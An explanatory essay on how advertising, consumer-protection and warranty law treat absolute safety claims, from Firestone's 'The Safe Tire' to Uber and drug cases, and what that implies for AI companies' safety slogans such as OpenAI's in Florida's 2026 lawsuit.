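# How the law treats absolute safety claims, and what that means for AI branding

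## Absolute safety claims and the laws that reach them

An absolute safety claim is a statement that a product or company is safe, with no limit on the conditions, the users or the degree of risk. Sellers have made such claims for tires, cigarettes and medicines, and regulators, rivals and customers have challenged them for over a century. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use the same vocabulary. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, put the words "Built with safety in mind" on its web page about parental controls. On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general sued the company. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a screenshot of those words, and its first numbered paragraph reads, in full, "Not so." Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) describes the screenshot.

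Florida's allegations have not been proven. A federal judge returned the suit to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), and later that month the state asked for a temporary injunction (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The slogan is a good place to start because it asserts so little. It describes how OpenAI built ChatGPT and does not state that ChatGPT is safe. A company can build a product with safety in mind and still sell something dangerous, so "Not so" answers the slogan only if parents take it to mean more than its words state.

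### Kinds of safety claim

One tire campaign illustrates most of the terms. From December 1967 to May 1968, Firestone advertised "The Safe Tire" and made an absolute claim, promising buyers a safe tire "no matter how much or how little you pay." The ad's text appears in *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order against the campaign by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising.

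A qualified claim gives the conditions under which it holds, the risk it concerns or the evidence behind it. "Safe at the pressure and load printed on the sidewall" would have been one. A comparative claim measures the product against something else. Firestone made one of these too, in an advertisement for a wider tire that would "stop 25% quicker" than regular ones. The number makes it sound bolder than "safe", but it promises less, since a car can stop 25% quicker and still hit the wall. (The FTC attacked that advertisement as well, because ten test runs on one wet surface could not support it.)

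A claim can also be express or implied. An express claim is stated in words, while an implied claim is an unstated message that reasonable people take from an advertisement, name or image. The FTC's Policy Statement on Deception (1983) gives the example of a Listerine label that put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line recommending the mouthwash for colds and sore throats. The claim about germs was express, but the Commission held that the two lines together also implied that Listerine could prevent or cure colds.

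An advertisement can make an absolute safety claim by implication. The FTC conceded that Firestone had never written that its tires were safe under all conditions of use, but found that its advertisement implied this. The advertisement paired the unqualified phrase "The Safe Tire" with a description of tests "far exceeding any driving condition you'll ever encounter", and did not indicate any limits to that safety. Florida needs a similar but larger inference from OpenAI's slogan, because "built with safety in mind" is weaker wording than "The Safe Tire".

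### Why an absolute claim is exposed

"Every tire we sell is safe" is a universal statement, so one defective tire makes it false. The FTC did not have to find one, because Firestone had stipulated (agreed for the purposes of the case) that even the industry's best manufacturing and inspection methods could not guarantee that every tire was free of defects. The agency's lawyers had stipulated in return that Firestone used due care and tried its best to apply those methods. Some defective tires were still bound to reach customers, so the unqualified promise was false despite that care.

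Engineers can call a product safe even if it carries some risk. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for committees that write product standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk here combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A committee identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones, the intended use and any foreseeable misuse. It then lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each, and reduces any that is too high, though some risk always remains. A tire that fails very rarely can be safe in this sense. But that judgment depends on particular users, uses and levels of risk, which an absolute claim leaves out.

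ISO/IEC warn that people often misunderstand "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and they advise drafters to avoid the word where they can. For example, they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" to "safe floor-covering".

Advertising law judges a claim by what buyers understand it to mean. Firestone argued that ordinary buyers took the campaign to mean that the company had done everything humanly and technically possible. It had a survey in which a large majority read the advertisement as something short of a guarantee. But 15.3% of a scientifically selected sample of tire buyers thought it meant that every Firestone tire was absolutely safe however it was used, or that every one was free of defects. The judges wrote that they would find it hard to overturn the FTC if the advertisement had misled 15% of the buying public, or even 10%.

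By statute, the court had to accept the FTC's findings of fact if evidence supported them, so the decision shows what the agency may find. A judge who didn't have to defer to the agency might weigh the same evidence differently. The FTC's order barred "The Safe Tire" and any similar phrase. It also barred any safety claim unless Firestone disclosed, clearly and close by, that inflation pressure, vehicle weight, wear and other operating conditions affect a tire's safety. In effect, the order required Firestone to qualify its absolute safety claims.

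A short disclosure is manageable for a tire, which has a handful of operating conditions, but harder to imagine for a chatbot that answers whatever its users type.

### What makes a claim deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" but does not define "deceptive." The FTC set out its test for deception in the 1983 Policy Statement, a letter to the chairman of a congressional committee that drew together the agency's past decisions. Two commissioners dissented. The letter is not a statute, but it has influence outside the agency. Florida's legislature, for example, has told courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations when they apply the state's own act.

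The FTC finds deception when a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what those consumers do.

Under the "likely to mislead" standard, the FTC does not have to show that an advertisement actually fooled a customer. The standard also covers some omissions. A half-truth, a true statement that leaves out a fact the buyer needs to understand it, is deceptive when it creates a false belief that the missing fact would have corrected. The agency looks at the overall impression and asks whether the seller had to say more to keep that impression from being false.

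The reasonable consumer test protects sellers from liability for silly interpretations. The Commission once observed that a US baker may sell "Danish pastry" even if a few people believe it all comes from Denmark. But an interpretation can be reasonable without being the only one or the most common one. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The practice need only mislead "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers. The agency also judges a message from the standpoint of the people it targets. OpenAI's slogan is on a page for parents, so under this test a reasonable parent's understanding of it would matter far more than a software engineer's.

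Disclosing a product's limits away from the claim itself does little to qualify the claim. According to the FTC, reasonable people may glance only at a headline, so accurate text below may not correct a false one. In the Listerine case, the maker included stock statements that the product could not absolutely prevent colds, but then promised fewer of them, and the Commission held that the disclaimers changed nothing. By that reasoning, a developer who lists a model's failures in a long technical report has probably not qualified the slogan on its home page.

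Materiality is usually easy to establish in a safety case. The Commission presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material, although the seller may rebut the presumption with evidence. It has also demanded "scrupulous accuracy" of safety advertising, a phrase from its Firestone decision.

The agency generally does not pursue puffery, the vague or exaggerated sales talk that ordinary buyers do not take seriously. It also looks closely before suing over goods that are cheap, bought often and easy for buyers to judge, because a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to lie about them. ChatGPT is cheap or free, and many people use it every day, but they cannot easily judge its safety, because most users would never see a failure that affects one in a million.

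### Who can act, and what they can win

Several different parties can take a seller to task over the same sentence.

| Who acts | Under what law | What they can win |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Section 5 of the FTC Act | An order to stop or qualify the claim; money for consumers by a slower route; up to $53,088 per violation of an existing order or of certain rules |
| State attorneys general | State consumer protection laws | Injunctions, restitution, and civil penalties for each violation |
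| Competitors | Lanham Act, Section 43(a) | An early injunction; the advertiser's profits; damages; the cost of corrective advertising; attorneys' fees in exceptional cases |
| Buyers | State consumer protection laws; warranty law | Damages, which many states multiply or set a minimum for; often attorneys' fees |
| Investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Federal securities laws | Damages for losses that a material misstatement caused; SEC penalties |
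| National authorities and consumers in the EU | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Orders and fines under national law; for consumers, compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract |
| Competition and Markets Authority and other UK enforcers | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Orders; fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover; criminal prosecution for some misleading actions |

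The FTC has limited power to obtain money for a first offence, though it looks like the strongest enforcer in this list, because of a case about payday loans. The agency sued a lender, Scott Tucker, for deceptive practices, going straight to federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to seek a "permanent injunction". The judge ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement, the surrender of ill-gotten profits. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). It reasoned that an injunction governs future conduct, while restitution compensates for past conduct. Congress had also created a separate route to money, with conditions attached, and was unlikely to have done so if Section 13(b) already offered the same money without them.

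On that separate route, the FTC must first bring the case in its own administrative proceeding and obtain a final cease-and-desist order. It can then ask a court, under Section 19, to compensate consumers, but it must satisfy the court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That would be hard to show against a company like Firestone, which the agency's own lawyers agreed had done its best. Section 13(b) had been the FTC's primary means of getting money for first-time violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

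A company that makes an unjustified safety claim for the first time mostly risks an FTC order, and it faces large penalties if it does so again. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) sets a maximum penalty of $53,088, which applies mainly to companies that break an existing FTC order or one of the agency's specific rules. The National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) gives as examples the rules on "Made in USA" labels, telemarketing, online subscriptions and reviews, none of which concerns the word "safe".

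State attorneys general can ask for penalties for a first violation. All fifty states have statutes modeled on the same idea as Section 5, as Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic UDAP*. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, along with an injunction, damages and disgorgement, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The total depends on what a court would count as one violation. If it counts each web page, the ceiling for the parental-controls slogan, which appears on one page, is $10,000. The ceiling would be tens of billions of dollars if the court counts each Floridian who uses ChatGPT, since the state puts their number in the millions. State attorneys general can also work with the FTC, which has been working with them since it lost the *AMG* case, according to the law firm Troutman's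 *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026).

Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark and false advertising statute, without waiting for a regulator to act. The competitor must show that the advertiser made a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising, that the statement deceives or tends to deceive a substantial part of its audience on a material point, and that it has injured or is likely to injure the competitor. If the statement is literally false, the court presumes deception. If it is only misleading, the competitor usually needs a consumer survey to prove deception. The literal meaning of "safe" is itself in dispute, so a plaintiff challenging that claim would be wise to plan for a survey.

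Buyers can sue under nearly all the state statutes, though Gillis and colleagues note that lobbying has weakened many of them and left Mississippi's with almost no force. Because individual losses are small, the significant cases tend to be class actions. In May 2026 Apple agreed to a proposed $250 million settlement with iPhone buyers over AI features that it had advertised before they were ready. That dispute did not concern safety, but the theory that people paid for a quality the product lacked would also apply to safety claims. Investors can sue too where a company's statements affect its share price, and Troutman notes that the SEC has already acted against companies that overstated their AI to investors.

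The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) sets a similar test. A practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though the facts in it are correct. In both cases, the practice must also be likely to lead that consumer to a "transactional decision", such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made. Under the preamble, the average consumer test is not statistical, so a survey like Firestone's would be evidence in a European court, but no particular percentage would settle the matter.

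The UK kept this approach after leaving the EU and gave its enforcers stronger powers. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* uses the same average-consumer and transactional-decision tests, and its rules on unfair practices took effect on April 6, 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can now find that a company has broken those rules and fine it without going to court first. After *AMG*, the FTC has no comparable power for a first false safety claim.

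## When "safe" is sales talk and when it is a statement of fact

A company accused of making a false safety claim will usually argue that the claim was puffery. The defense is attractive because judges treat puffery as a question of law and can decide it from the words of the advertisement, so a company can win without ever having to show that its product is safe. Prosser and Keeton wrote in their treatise on torts that a seller is free to "lie his head off" as long as the lies stay vague.

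### How context gives a vague word meaning

In *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc*, Judge E. Grady Jolly (2000) wrote for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that a statement is one of fact if evidence can show whether it is true or false. Courts often use this test to separate fact from sales talk, or puffery. Puffery takes at least two forms. It can be a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying on it, or a general claim of superiority so vague that it expresses only an opinion.

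Papa John's had used the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." since 1995. Pizza Hut sued under the Lanham Act, and a jury found the slogan false or misleading. The trial court banned the slogan and awarded Pizza Hut $467,619.75 for the cost of corrective advertisements. The Fifth Circuit reversed. It held that the slogan, standing alone, was puffery because nobody can measure whether one pizza is "better" than another.

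But Papa John's also used the slogan in advertisements that contrasted its "fresh, vine-ripened tomatoes" with its competitors' remanufactured paste, and its fresh dough and filtered water with frozen dough and tap water. Although these comparisons were true, Pizza Hut had evidence that the differences did not measurably affect the pizza, which was enough for the jury to find the advertisements misleading. The court reasoned that by ending such an advertisement with the slogan, Papa John's had "given definition" to the word "better" and turned an opinion into a misleading statement of fact.

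Pizza Hut lost anyway, because it could not show that the message affected what people bought. A study by Papa John's found that 48% of respondents thought Papa John's had better ingredients than other national chains, but they could have formed that view by eating the pizza. This gap would probably matter less in a safety case, where materiality is usually easier to show.

A seller can turn "safe" from sales talk into a statement of fact, as Firestone did when it put "The Safe Tire" next to a description of its tests.

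### Three courts on one sentence

Taxi companies in several states sued Uber over its safety advertising. Uber's website promised the "safest ride on the road", which it explained as "setting the strictest safety standards possible" and then working to improve them every day. Three federal judges considered this language and disagreed about it.

In July 2015, in *L.A. Taxi Cooperative, Inc. v. Uber Technologies, Inc.*, Judge Jon Tigar of the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case on the ground that Uber's safety claims were puffery. He thought that "strictest safety standards possible" described something testable, and that a reader who saw the phrase in the context of the whole campaign could conclude that an Uber ride was objectively safer than a taxi ride, meaning that the rider was statistically less likely to be harmed.

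Five months later, a federal judge in Texas held that the same words were puffery in *Greater Houston Transportation Company v. Uber Technologies, Inc.*, according to Rebecca Tushnet (2016), a Harvard law professor who blogs about advertising cases. Uber had added that the specifics varied with local rules and that it "aimed" to exceed them, which made the claim relative and aspirational. The judge considered "safest ride on the road" too sweeping to verify. A New York federal judge took a similar view in September 2016 in *XYZ Two Way Radio Service v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (Tushnet, 2016). The judge pointed out that if Uber had literally set the strictest standards possible at the outset, it could not have improved them every day, so the sentence was hyperbole.

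These judges disagreed about how to treat absolute claims. Tigar applied a Ninth Circuit test under which a claim about the "specific or absolute characteristics" of a product may be a statement of fact. The Texas judge treated the "massive scope" of Uber's promise as a reason nobody would believe it. The same judge held that "safer than a taxi" was a factual claim that Uber might have to defend. The odd result is that a company with weak evidence would run less legal risk by calling itself the safest in the world than by making a narrower comparison.

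The California ruling came at an early stage of the case, when a judge has to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true. It allowed the taxi companies to try to prove that Uber's claims were false, but did not decide whether they were. Another federal court in California also rejected Uber's puffery and aspiration defenses, according to Carlton Fields' *More Bad News for Uber*.

### The Green Guides and words with many meanings

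The FTC has taken nearly the opposite approach to vagueness in environmental advertising. Before publishing the 2012 revision of its *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims*, known as the Green Guides, the agency commissioned a survey on what people understand by words like "green" and "eco-friendly".

Harris Interactive's *Green Marketing Survey Methodology Report* (2009) explains how the polling firm did this. In August 2009, 3,777 US adults completed the survey online. The researchers tried each claim on wrapping paper, a laundry basket and kitchen flooring, and used "new and improved" as a control. Tushnet (2019), in *On Puffery*, lists what respondents took the general environmental claims to mean:

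| Meaning taken from "green" or "eco-friendly" | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Made from recycled materials | 61% |
| Recyclable | 59% |
| Made with renewable materials | 54% |
| Biodegradable | 53% |
| Made with renewable energy | 48% |
| Non-toxic | 45% |
| Compostable | 40% |
| No negative environmental impact | 27% |

The exact percentages may be off. Only 9% of the people invited took part, all from a panel Harris Interactive had recruited, and Hispanic adults made up 5.6% of the sample against 13.5% of the population. Harris Interactive calculated weights to correct for this, but the FTC asked for unweighted tables. Still, most of the percentages are so large that even a considerable error would not change the main finding that many people hear specific promises in a general word.

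The FTC concluded that an unqualified claim like "eco-friendly" probably conveys far-reaching benefits, and perhaps that the product does no environmental harm. A seller has to be able to prove the claim under every reasonable interpretation, which is almost never possible, so the agency advises against making such claims without qualification. It treats "non-toxic" separately, as a claim that a product is harmless to both people and the environment.

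The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of Section 5, not a binding rule. When it issued them, the FTC explained that a seller complies with the law if it can show that its own customers understand a claim differently. Having expert customers may not help a seller much, though. In the survey, people with a strong interest in the environment and people with little interest both read specific benefits into "green".

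Courts have excused sellers on the ground that a word means different things to different people. In Tushnet's example, a court found the slogan "America's Favorite Pasta" too vague to be false, because "favorite" might mean the pasta people buy most or the one they like best but can't often afford. Tushnet finds the FTC's view more convincing. If a substantial number of buyers take a specific and false meaning from a vague word, they are misled, whatever the others think.

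"Safe" seems at least as open to this treatment as "green". Parents who see it on a toy might take it to mean that the paint contains no lead, no small parts come off and the fabric won't catch fire. But the Guides cover only environmental claims, so the FTC would need to establish what people understand by "safe" for each product.

### Whether anyone relies on puffery

The puffery defense assumes that buyers ignore this kind of talk. Ivan Preston, whose work is the basis of most modern study of puffery, argued that this assumption arose by mistake. According to Tushnet's summary of the history, nineteenth-century courts refused to help buyers who could easily have checked a seller's statement, but did help those who could not. Later courts turned this into a rule that buyers treat certain claims as meaningless, although someone reading a national advertisement was in a very different position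 from a buyer who could have inspected a horse.

*The Best Puffery Article Ever* (Hoffman, 2006) reviews consumer research on puffery. In one early study of national commercials, respondents believed 39.6% of the puffing claims on average, and 69% believed that Head & Shoulders shampoo "lathers nice". In another, people believed that a medicine gave "fast and gentle" relief about as often as they believed the factual claim that children's doctors recommended the brand most. A third study found no significant difference in believability between types of puffery such as "best", "better" and "good". In that study, 39% to 41% of respondents found such claims believable and 27% to 34% found them unbelievable.

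This is good evidence that the assumption is wrong, but it doesn't show how much harm puffery does. A person who believes a shampoo lathers nicely, and finds that it does, has lost nothing. Hoffman also describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately overbrewed coffee and told some subjects it had "no bitterness". Those subjects were more likely to find the coffee not bitter. But "no bitterness" is close to a factual claim, so the experiment is weaker evidence about puffery in the strict sense.

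The more relevant figure for safety is probably the share of people who infer a false fact from a vague claim. In the study of commercials, respondents believed 11% of the implied factual claims. That is far below 39.6%, but 11% of a safety slogan's audience could be many people, and the judges in the Firestone case were reluctant to overturn the FTC even if an advertisement misled only 10%.

The FTC has acted as though puffery works. In 1977 it ordered the sugar company C&H not to call its granulated sugar superior to other brands without proof. In 1995 C&H persuaded the agency to let it use lines such as "C&H tastes best", because competitors could make similar boasts and were taking advantage of C&H's silence. Tushnet points out that C&H could have needed puffery to compete only if puffery affected what people bought.

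### The case for keeping the defense

Judges worry about what would happen without the puffery defense. In the pizza case, the Fifth Circuit repeated its earlier warning that if every boast counted as a statement of fact, the advertising industry "would have to be liquidated in short order." Every restaurant that claims to serve the best burger in town would need a survey to back that up. Hoffman grants that puffery also helps build brands, which can be a guide to quality, and that some buyers enjoy the optimism.

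Economists have argued that the market corrects puffery, since disappointed customers learn to distrust a seller who exaggerates. On this view, policing puffery may backfire, because buyers will assume that the regulator has removed all the lies and be less careful. Hoffman replies that people are more inclined to believe puffery about products they already know and like, so experience does not reliably correct it. The economists' argument is weaker still for safety, which customers can rarely judge from experience.

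Tushnet defends a narrower version of the doctrine. She argues that judges are well placed to recognize claims that are too hard for a court to judge true or false, and should dismiss them for that reason instead of guessing at what consumers believe. Exaggeration alone would no longer be a defense, nor would vagueness if a substantial number of buyers took a provable meaning from the words. "Safest ride on the road" would then be harder to dismiss, since a court can compare rates of crashes and assaults.

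Hoffman would go further and presume sellers liable for vague, exaggerated boasts, so that sellers rather than courts would have to weigh the costs and benefits of making them. About a decade later, the judges in the Uber cases were still asking whether a reasonable buyer would rely on the words.

### What turns safety talk into fact

Courts most consistently treat a safety claim as a statement of fact when it makes a comparison. The Texas judge found that "safer than a taxi" was potentially measurable, even though Uber had put "we're confident that" in front of it. A Colorado federal court held that a jury could take "safest" to mean the competing product most likely to keep people from harm. In a New Mexico case about dental products, the court found that "safer" was verifiable and that buyers might reasonably assume the seller had done some testing.

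Checkable detail matters almost as much. "Background checks you can trust" was puffery in both California and Texas, but Uber's description of its county, federal and multi-state screening counted as a statement of fact. Its claim that a $1 "Safe Rides Fee" supported "the safest possible platform" did too. The Texas judge reasoned that customers could take this to mean Uber was spending their dollar on safety improvements.

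Specific details can also help a careful seller defend a safety claim as true. Uber said its checks were "often more rigorous" than those for taxi drivers, and disclosed on its website that they depended on local rules. The New York judge held that these statements were not false, largely because of those qualifications.

Aspirational wording only partly protects a company. Uber wrote that it was "committed to improving the already best in class safety" of its platform. Tigar accepted that readers might dismiss the commitment as puffery, but not the assertion that Uber's safety was already the best in its class. OpenAI's "Built with safety in mind" contains no such assertion. On its own it resembles Uber's commitment, so Florida's case would be stronger if it could point to more specific statements around the slogan. A company can also stress its priorities so insistently that it makes a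 claim about the product. In lawsuits over unintended acceleration, a California federal court held that a Toyota campaign presenting the company as "obsessing over" safety went beyond puffery.

Courts are less settled on statements to the press. The Texas judge thought people more likely to take Uber's answers to reporters as objective information, because the company gave them in response to public concern about safety. Tigar dismissed the claims based on such answers, holding that the First Amendment protected them because they appeared in independent news articles on a matter of public concern. Under his ruling, Uber could go to trial for saying on its own website that every ride was safer than a taxi, but a spokesperson could tell a journalist the same thing without facing a false advertising claim.

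## When a safety claim becomes a binding promise

The FTC and the taxi companies argued that an advertisement misled people. A buyer can make the simpler complaint that the seller's promise about the product was false. An express warranty is a statement of fact or a promise about goods that becomes part of the bargain and binds the seller. To enforce it, the buyer doesn't have to show that the seller lied or was careless, or even that the product was badly made.

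### A windshield that would not shatter

In May 1930 Sam Baxter bought a Ford Model A sedan from St. John Motors, a dealer in Washington State. Ford supplied its dealers with sales catalogues that advertised a shatter-proof windshield "so made that it will not fly or shatter under the hardest impact." That October, a passing car threw up a pebble that struck Baxter's windshield. Glass flew into his left eye, and he lost the eye.

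Baxter sued Ford and the dealer, but the trial judge dismissed the case before it reached the jury. Ford argued that Baxter had bought the car from the dealer and had no contract with Ford. Lawyers call that contractual link "privity", and sellers had long argued that no warranty could exist without it. In *Baxter v. Ford Motor Co* (1932), the Washington Supreme Court rejected Ford's argument. It reasoned that an ordinary buyer can't tell by looking at a windshield whether it will shatter, so he has to trust the manufacturer. The judges also thought the old rule no longer suited the way business worked. Manufacturers now created demand through radio, billboards and print, and it would be unjust to let them use false descriptions to do so and then avoid liability because they had no contract with the buyer.

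Baxter won the second trial. This time Ford appealed, arguing that the judge should not have excluded an expert who would have testified that nobody made a better windshield. In its second decision, *Baxter v. Ford Motor Co* (1934), the court held that the testimony was immaterial. Ford had a duty to know that what it told buyers was true, and its honest belief was no excuse. The trial judge had told the jury that there was no proof of fraud, but Ford was still liable because of how it had described a windshield that may have been the best on the market. If Ford had promised only the best glass available, the expert's testimony might have won it the case.

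### Two general rules

Nearly every state has adopted the sales provisions of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute. Under Section 2-313, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (2014), a seller creates an express warranty when a statement of fact, promise, or description of the goods becomes "part of the basis of the bargain." The seller doesn't need to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. Opinions and praise don't create a warranty, so a seller can again argue that a claim was puffery.

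The other rule is Section 402B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute that state courts may choose to follow. Under this rule, a business that sells goods and misrepresents a material fact about them to the public is liable for physical harm to a consumer who justifiably relied on the statement. The business is liable even if it was honest and careful, and even if the consumer bought nothing from it. The section's first illustration is based on Baxter's windshield.

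The Supreme Court of California applied both rules to an absolute safety claim in *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975). Louise Hauter had given her 13-year-old son Fred a "Golfing Gizmo", a golf ball on a long cord for backyard practice. The manufacturer had printed "Completely Safe Ball Will Not Hit Player" on the carton. When Fred swung, the cord caught on his club, and the ball hit him on the head and caused brain damage. A jury sided with the manufacturer, but the trial judge overrode the verdict and the state supreme court upheld that decision.

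The manufacturer argued that the claim held only for players who hit the ball squarely. The court pointed out that the manufacturer sold the Gizmo to beginners, who rarely do, and held that the customer's reasonable belief mattered, not the seller's intent. It also rejected the puffery defense, partly because the claim was so broad. The Texas judge in the Uber litigation, by contrast, treated breadth as a reason not to take a claim seriously. But the Gizmo's claim was about one event, and anyone could check whether the ball had hit a player.

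Vaguer assurances are less likely to count as warranties. Bexis (2014), whose blog follows drug and device litigation from the defense side, welcomed a Third Circuit decision against a plaintiff who could point only to a general statement that a drug was safe and effective. OpenAI's "Built with safety in mind" would be even weaker as a warranty, since it does not state that the product is safe.

### The painkiller that was "as harmless as aspirin"

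In July 1967, Glenn Crocker, a 49-year-old carpenter, suffered a double hernia and frostbitten fingers while working in a cold storage vault. That same month, Winthrop Laboratories began selling a new painkiller, Talwin, after extensive testing and federal approval. Before the launch, Time quoted Arthur Keats, a Baylor doctor who worked on the drug, as predicting that it would eliminate the fear of addiction in patients with chronic pain.

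A Winthrop sales representative told Crocker's surgeon that Talwin was as harmless as aspirin and that he could prescribe it for as long as he liked. The surgeon let Crocker use it freely, and Crocker became addicted. In June 1968 he entered a hospital to withdraw from the drug, but left after six days with very little tolerance for strong medicines. Another doctor came to his home and injected him with Demerol, a narcotic, and Crocker died soon afterwards.

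His widow sued. The jury found that Winthrop had told doctors that Talwin would not cause physical dependence, that the surgeon had relied on this, and that the dependence had contributed to Crocker's death. But it also found that Crocker's reaction was unusual and that Winthrop could not reasonably have foreseen it given the medical knowledge of the time. An intermediate appeals court treated these findings as a complete defense.

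The Supreme Court of Texas disagreed in *Crocker v. Winthrop Lab., Div. of Sterling Drug, Inc* (1974). It would not hold Winthrop liable merely for failing to warn, because the jury had judged the missing warning by facts that emerged later, and a company generally has to warn only of dangers that it knows of or should know of. But Winthrop had gone further and stated that the drug was free of any danger of addiction. Relying on Section 402B, the court held that when a company makes such a claim and a doctor relies on it, the company is liable if the claim proves false and harm results, "however rare the susceptibility of the user."

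If Winthrop had told doctors that its trials had found no addiction so far, it would probably have won. That statement may well have been true, whereas its actual claim depended on how every future patient would react. At the trial, Winthrop's own witness, Keats, agreed that a "tremendous number" of people developed an addiction to Talwin. A survey published the following year, *Mental and emotional disturbance with pentazocine (Talwin) use* (1975), counted 197 reported cases of addiction, only six of which involved the oral form.

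### The Bronco that was not defective

On June 9, 1986, Nancy Denny braked hard in her Ford Bronco II to avoid a deer, and it rolled over and severely injured her. Ford had never promised that the Bronco II wouldn't roll over. She and her husband sued Ford for negligence, strict products liability (which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product) and breach of the implied warranty of merchantability. The law adds that warranty to sales by merchants, whatever they advertise, and it guarantees, among other things, that the goods are fit for their ordinary purposes.

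The Dennys presented evidence that the Bronco II's high center of gravity, narrow track and short wheelbase made it much more likely to roll over than an ordinary car. Ford answered that those features helped it cross rough ground. Ford's engineer testified that he wouldn't recommend the vehicle to someone who mainly wanted a passenger car. But Ford told its sales staff in a marketing manual to mention that the vehicle was suitable for commuting and for suburban and city driving. The manual also suggested that four-wheel drive would appeal to women who worried about driving their children through snow and ice. The Dennys testified that they had bought the Bronco II for that kind of safety and had no interest in driving off-road.

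The jury found that the Bronco II was not defective, but that Ford had breached the implied warranty. The court awarded Denny $1.2 million. Ford argued that the two findings contradicted each other, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked New York's highest court whether they were consistent.

In *Denny v. Ford Motor Co.* (1995), the New York Court of Appeals held that a jury could reject a strict liability claim and still find a breach of warranty, because the two claims use different tests. In a strict liability case, the jury weighs a design's risks against its benefits, so it could count the Bronco II's off-road value in Ford's favor. In a warranty case, the jury asks only whether the product was minimally safe for its ordinary purpose. Ford had sold the Bronco II for everyday driving, and the jury could find it unfit for that even if the design was sensible for off-road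 use. The Second Circuit affirmed the award in March 1996.

The New York judges expected the two tests to give the same answer in most cases, and a dissenting judge would have used the risk-benefit test for both claims. Some other states have merged the claims by statute. Still, a company can't always defend a product by pointing to the use its engineers intended if it marketed the product for a different one. A similar argument could apply to a driver-assistance system sold under a name like Autopilot.

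### Why federal law may not protect a promise

Federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. Companies often prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones, and a 1969 statute gave cigarette makers one. It required a health warning on every pack and barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labeled cigarettes.

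Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family sued three cigarette companies under New Jersey law, and a jury awarded her husband $400,000 because one of them, Liggett, had breached express warranties in its advertising. The jury awarded nothing to her estate because it found her 80% responsible. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide which of the family's claims federal cigarette-labeling laws allowed.

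It held that the family could not argue that the companies' advertising after 1969 should have carried more warnings, because the state would then be imposing a requirement. But the warranty claim survived. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, reasoned that a warranty's requirements come from the company that gives it. If a cigarette maker promised to pay the medical bills of any smoker who developed emphysema, nobody would think the state had imposed that duty. Three other justices would have let all the claims proceed, so the warranty claim had seven votes.

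Justice Antonin Scalia objected that a promise binds a company only because state law enforces it, so a duty to honor a warranty is a state requirement too. Stevens conceded that Scalia might be right if Congress had pre-empted state "liability", but Congress had used the word "requirement". The protection for warranty claims therefore depends on how Congress words a statute. If Congress overrides state laws on AI, a similar choice of words could determine whether a developer's own promises remain enforceable.

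### Limits on warranty claims

Courts disagree about whether a buyer must have relied on the seller's statement. According to LexisNexis' *Drafting Landmines*, a slim majority of those that have considered the question do not require reliance, some require specific proof of it, and others presume it unless the seller proves otherwise. The Third Circuit took a middle position in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1990). It held that Rose Cipollone's family had to show that she knew of the advertisements, and that Liggett could then defeat the claim by proving that she hadn't believed them. The jury had not had to consider either question, so the court ordered a new trial on the warranty claim.

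This rule favors companies whose products have a bad reputation. A buyer who has read that chatbots make things up will find it harder to claim that she believed an advertisement promising a chatbot that never does.

Privity is less of an obstacle than it was in 1930. Washington dropped the requirement for Baxter's claim, and a California appeals court repeated in 2024 that an express warranty claim does not require privity, as Syfert's *Greenman v. Yuba Power Prods., Inc* records. The rule still varies from state to state.

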